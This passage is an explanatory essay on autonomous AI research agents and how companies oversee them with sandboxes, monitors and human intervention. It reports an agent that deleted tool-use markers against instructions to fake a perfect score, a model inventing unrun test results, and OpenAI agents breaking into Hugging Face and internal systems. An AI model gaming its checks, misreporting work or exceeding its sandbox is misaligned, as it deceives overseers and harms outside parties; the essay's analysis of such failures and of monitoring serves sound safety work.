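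An agent that tries hundreds of changes will also keep a few that scored well by luck. VibeCodeHQ, in a second-hand account of a single run, reports that all the improvements carried over to a model with twice as many layers. If that is right, luck is unlikely to explain most of them.

Some critics told Fortune (2026) that Karpathy had only rediscovered part of AutoML, automated methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to design models. If they are right, running experiments without step-by-step approval is hardly new. However, a language model can write almost any code within its one file, while older methods usually choose from options that people have listed.

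Autoresearch has the same weakness as the goal-driven search in the maze. It discards any change that doesn't immediately improve the score, so it can't accept a worse design now to reach a better one later.

### An archive of agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that keeps some of its worse designs. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Proving this is impossible in practice, so the Darwin version makes the change and tests it.

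It starts with one coding agent. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
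4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Only the program around the language model changes, for example to let the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting the whole file. The main tests came after 80 rounds and used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

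| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The gain on Polyglot shrinks from 24 points on the 50 tasks to 16.5 on the full set. This may be because picking the best of many agents on only 50 tasks favours those that happen to suit those tasks. That is more likely than the 50 tasks being easier, since the starting agent scored about the same on both sets. The last two rows are good evidence that most of the improvement was real, because the agents did well with a model and a benchmark that weren't used to develop them.

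Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler versions, and both did worse on both benchmarks. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents didn't help with later changes. This version improved quickly at first and then levelled off. The other had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made every later improvement harder.

The second comparison shows that being able to go back is useful, but not that an archive is better than autoresearch's rule, which would have discarded the bad change at once. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent is more informative. Its ancestors in rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, and a rule that required progress at every step would have ended that line of descent. Another line might have done just as well, so one run can't show how much such a rule would lower the final score.

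Some of these dips may also have been due to chance. If an agent solves 40% of tasks on average, its score on a set of 60 tasks will often be six percentage points too high or too low. A strict progress rule would reject some real improvements. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to judge a whole family of related agents rather than rely on a single score, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

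Unlike autoresearch, this system was slow enough for people to approve every change. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced a new agent roughly every four hours. Reading 80 changes in that time is manageable. A reviewer would have done more harm by rejecting the two agents with lower scores than by taking time to read the changes.

Zhang and colleagues limited what their agents could do instead of approving each step. Every agent ran in a sandbox with a strict time limit and limited network access. It could modify its own code but not the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The archive recorded where each change came from, so people could inspect it afterwards. The researchers found no sign of harmful behaviour.

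Some other systems lack one of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. That may make them better at finding improvements, but it gives people fewer fixed parts to rely on when checking the results.

### A perfect score without doing the task

A sandbox limits what an agent can affect, but the search still favours agents based on their score. An agent can therefore stay within those limits and score well by doing the wrong thing.

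This happened when Zhang and colleagues used their system on a different problem. The language model sometimes reported invented results from tests it had not run. They wanted the system to find an agent that didn't do this.

To detect invented results, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points.

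One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress, such as removing claims about tools it hadn't used. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, without solving the problem. Although instructed not to change the markers in the record, it had removed them, so the checking program found nothing wrong.

The sandbox worked as intended. The mistake was to leave part of the measurement system in code the agent could edit, protected only by a written instruction. If a separate program had added the markers, the agent couldn't have removed them. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program itself from the agents, and report that this kind of cheating was more common when it wasn't hidden.

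Autoresearch avoids this problem by putting the evaluation code off limits, but its measure can still reward the wrong thing. A model that learns fastest in five minutes may not be the best after a month of training, yet the measure still favours it. The test on a larger model was useful because it checked the changes under conditions the agent hadn't optimised for.

People can find such failures afterward if they look. The false perfect score was easy to explain because the archive contained the exact change that produced it. Someone who looked only at the scores would have chosen that agent as the best.

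### Thirty thousand agents at once

AI companies now run research agents on too large a scale for humans to approve each step. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Agents on the platform made more than a billion decisions that month.

At 16 seconds each, a billion approvals would take about 4.4 million hours, or a month's work for nearly 28,000 full-time reviewers. That is almost one reviewer for each agent, and they would all suffer from approval fatigue.

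At Anthropic, a monitoring program instead of a person reviews every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August the program blocked one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second program examines what the agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. At half an hour per case, reviewing them would take 25 hours a week.

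The low block rate means that false alarms can hardly slow the research down, but it is much weaker evidence about the catch rate. If one decision in 10,000 were dangerous, a program that blocked one in 47,000 would catch at most 21% of the dangerous ones. If only one in a million were dangerous, the program could catch them all, and most of its blocks would be false alarms. To measure the catch rate, Anthropic would need to plant known bad actions or have people check a random sample.

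Agents also do a growing share of the research itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The company says Claude doesn't work with full autonomy in any area it measured.

### How often people step in

People still steer research agents a lot, even when they don't approve each action. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

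A researcher may step in to save time or because she has changed her mind, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that the agents would have failed without help. OpenAI also used an AI system to classify the tasks, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with people simply handing over half a day's work and returning when it is done.

The interventions are closer to vetoes than to approvals, because the agent keeps working until somebody notices a problem. The person therefore spends time only where it seems useful.

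People also still choose the goals. High-level planning is only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produce, and the company says its staff set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI calls the current system an automated "research intern" and wants to have an automated "AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the latter as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less human supervision.

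OpenAI has an interest in presenting its progress as fast and well controlled. In August, its researchers ran more experiments per person than ever, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company's computing power had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

### Finished papers that the experts rejected

Research agents have become very good at tasks with a clear right answer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems given the code and data behind a published paper reproduced its results about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, they had nearly mastered the test. New research is harder to evaluate because nobody has the answer in advance.

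In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. They gave the agent each question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

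Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in the surrounding software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing.

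The agents were weak at deciding what the results meant and what to do next. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for the model.

Kirgis and colleagues had expected the agents to rush, so they set a rule that an agent couldn't start writing for 48 hours. But a subagent (a helper that the main agent calls on) could lift the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. This made the limit weak, like the trade limits that Citigroup's traders could raise themselves.

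Automated review of the finished drafts didn't solve the problem either. In fifteen rounds, the agents' reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents needed to start again, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. The program may also reject every paper, good or bad, and neither of these papers was good enough to test this.

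The study has obvious limits. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered both in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore less likely to come from one model or program, but two rejected papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at research in general.

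Approving every experiment probably wouldn't have fixed these papers, because the individual experiments ran properly. A few minutes of discussion with an expert at the fifth hour, when one agent was about to abandon its other ideas, could have done more. A thorough review at the end takes days and comes after the agent has spent its six days on the wrong approach. Nobody has tested this kind of early discussion, but it fits the finding that users of Claude Code reject far more plans than commands.

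Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and provided code to reproduce their results. They knew that experts would judge the whole paper, while the Darwin Gödel Machine selected agents by a numerical score. This difference may have affected how much the agents cheated, though the models and tasks also differed.

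### What a failed boundary costs

Running without approval saves time only while agents stay within their boundaries. In 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated environments for training. This kill switch stopped harmless work as well as dangerous work.

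OpenAI restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. The computing power used for such training fell sharply while teams adapted their work. In two weeks, autoresearch could run about 4,000 of its five-minute experiments on one GPU.

OpenAI added a further restriction on 7 August, requiring a new model, Astra, to run in more secure environments after early evidence suggested it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to training models of Astra's class fell by another 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%.

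That increase offset about 85% of the fall in GPU use by Astra-class models. Based on these figures, total GPU use in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. So the restriction mostly moved GPUs away from the company's most capable model instead of leaving them idle. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much progress it lost. The fall in Astra-class use is a poor measure of lost research, because some of the earlier Astra work tested the new safeguards.

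Tighter boundaries from the start would also have slowed the work, so some of the time lost to the pause would have been lost anyway. But a break-in also harms people outside the company, who gain nothing from the faster experiments, so a company that counts only its own lost training time will spend too little on its sandboxes.

The companies have responded with stronger automatic controls and more monitoring instead of going back to approving every step. OpenAI has hardened its research environments, extended its monitoring and begun to require stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, so that it can stop a model's development if a problem appears. Anthropic uses its two monitoring programs and sends the most serious cases to people.

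Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to its systems and data comparable to its own staff's. The evaluators could plant known bad actions among the billion that agents take each month and publish how many the monitor stops.
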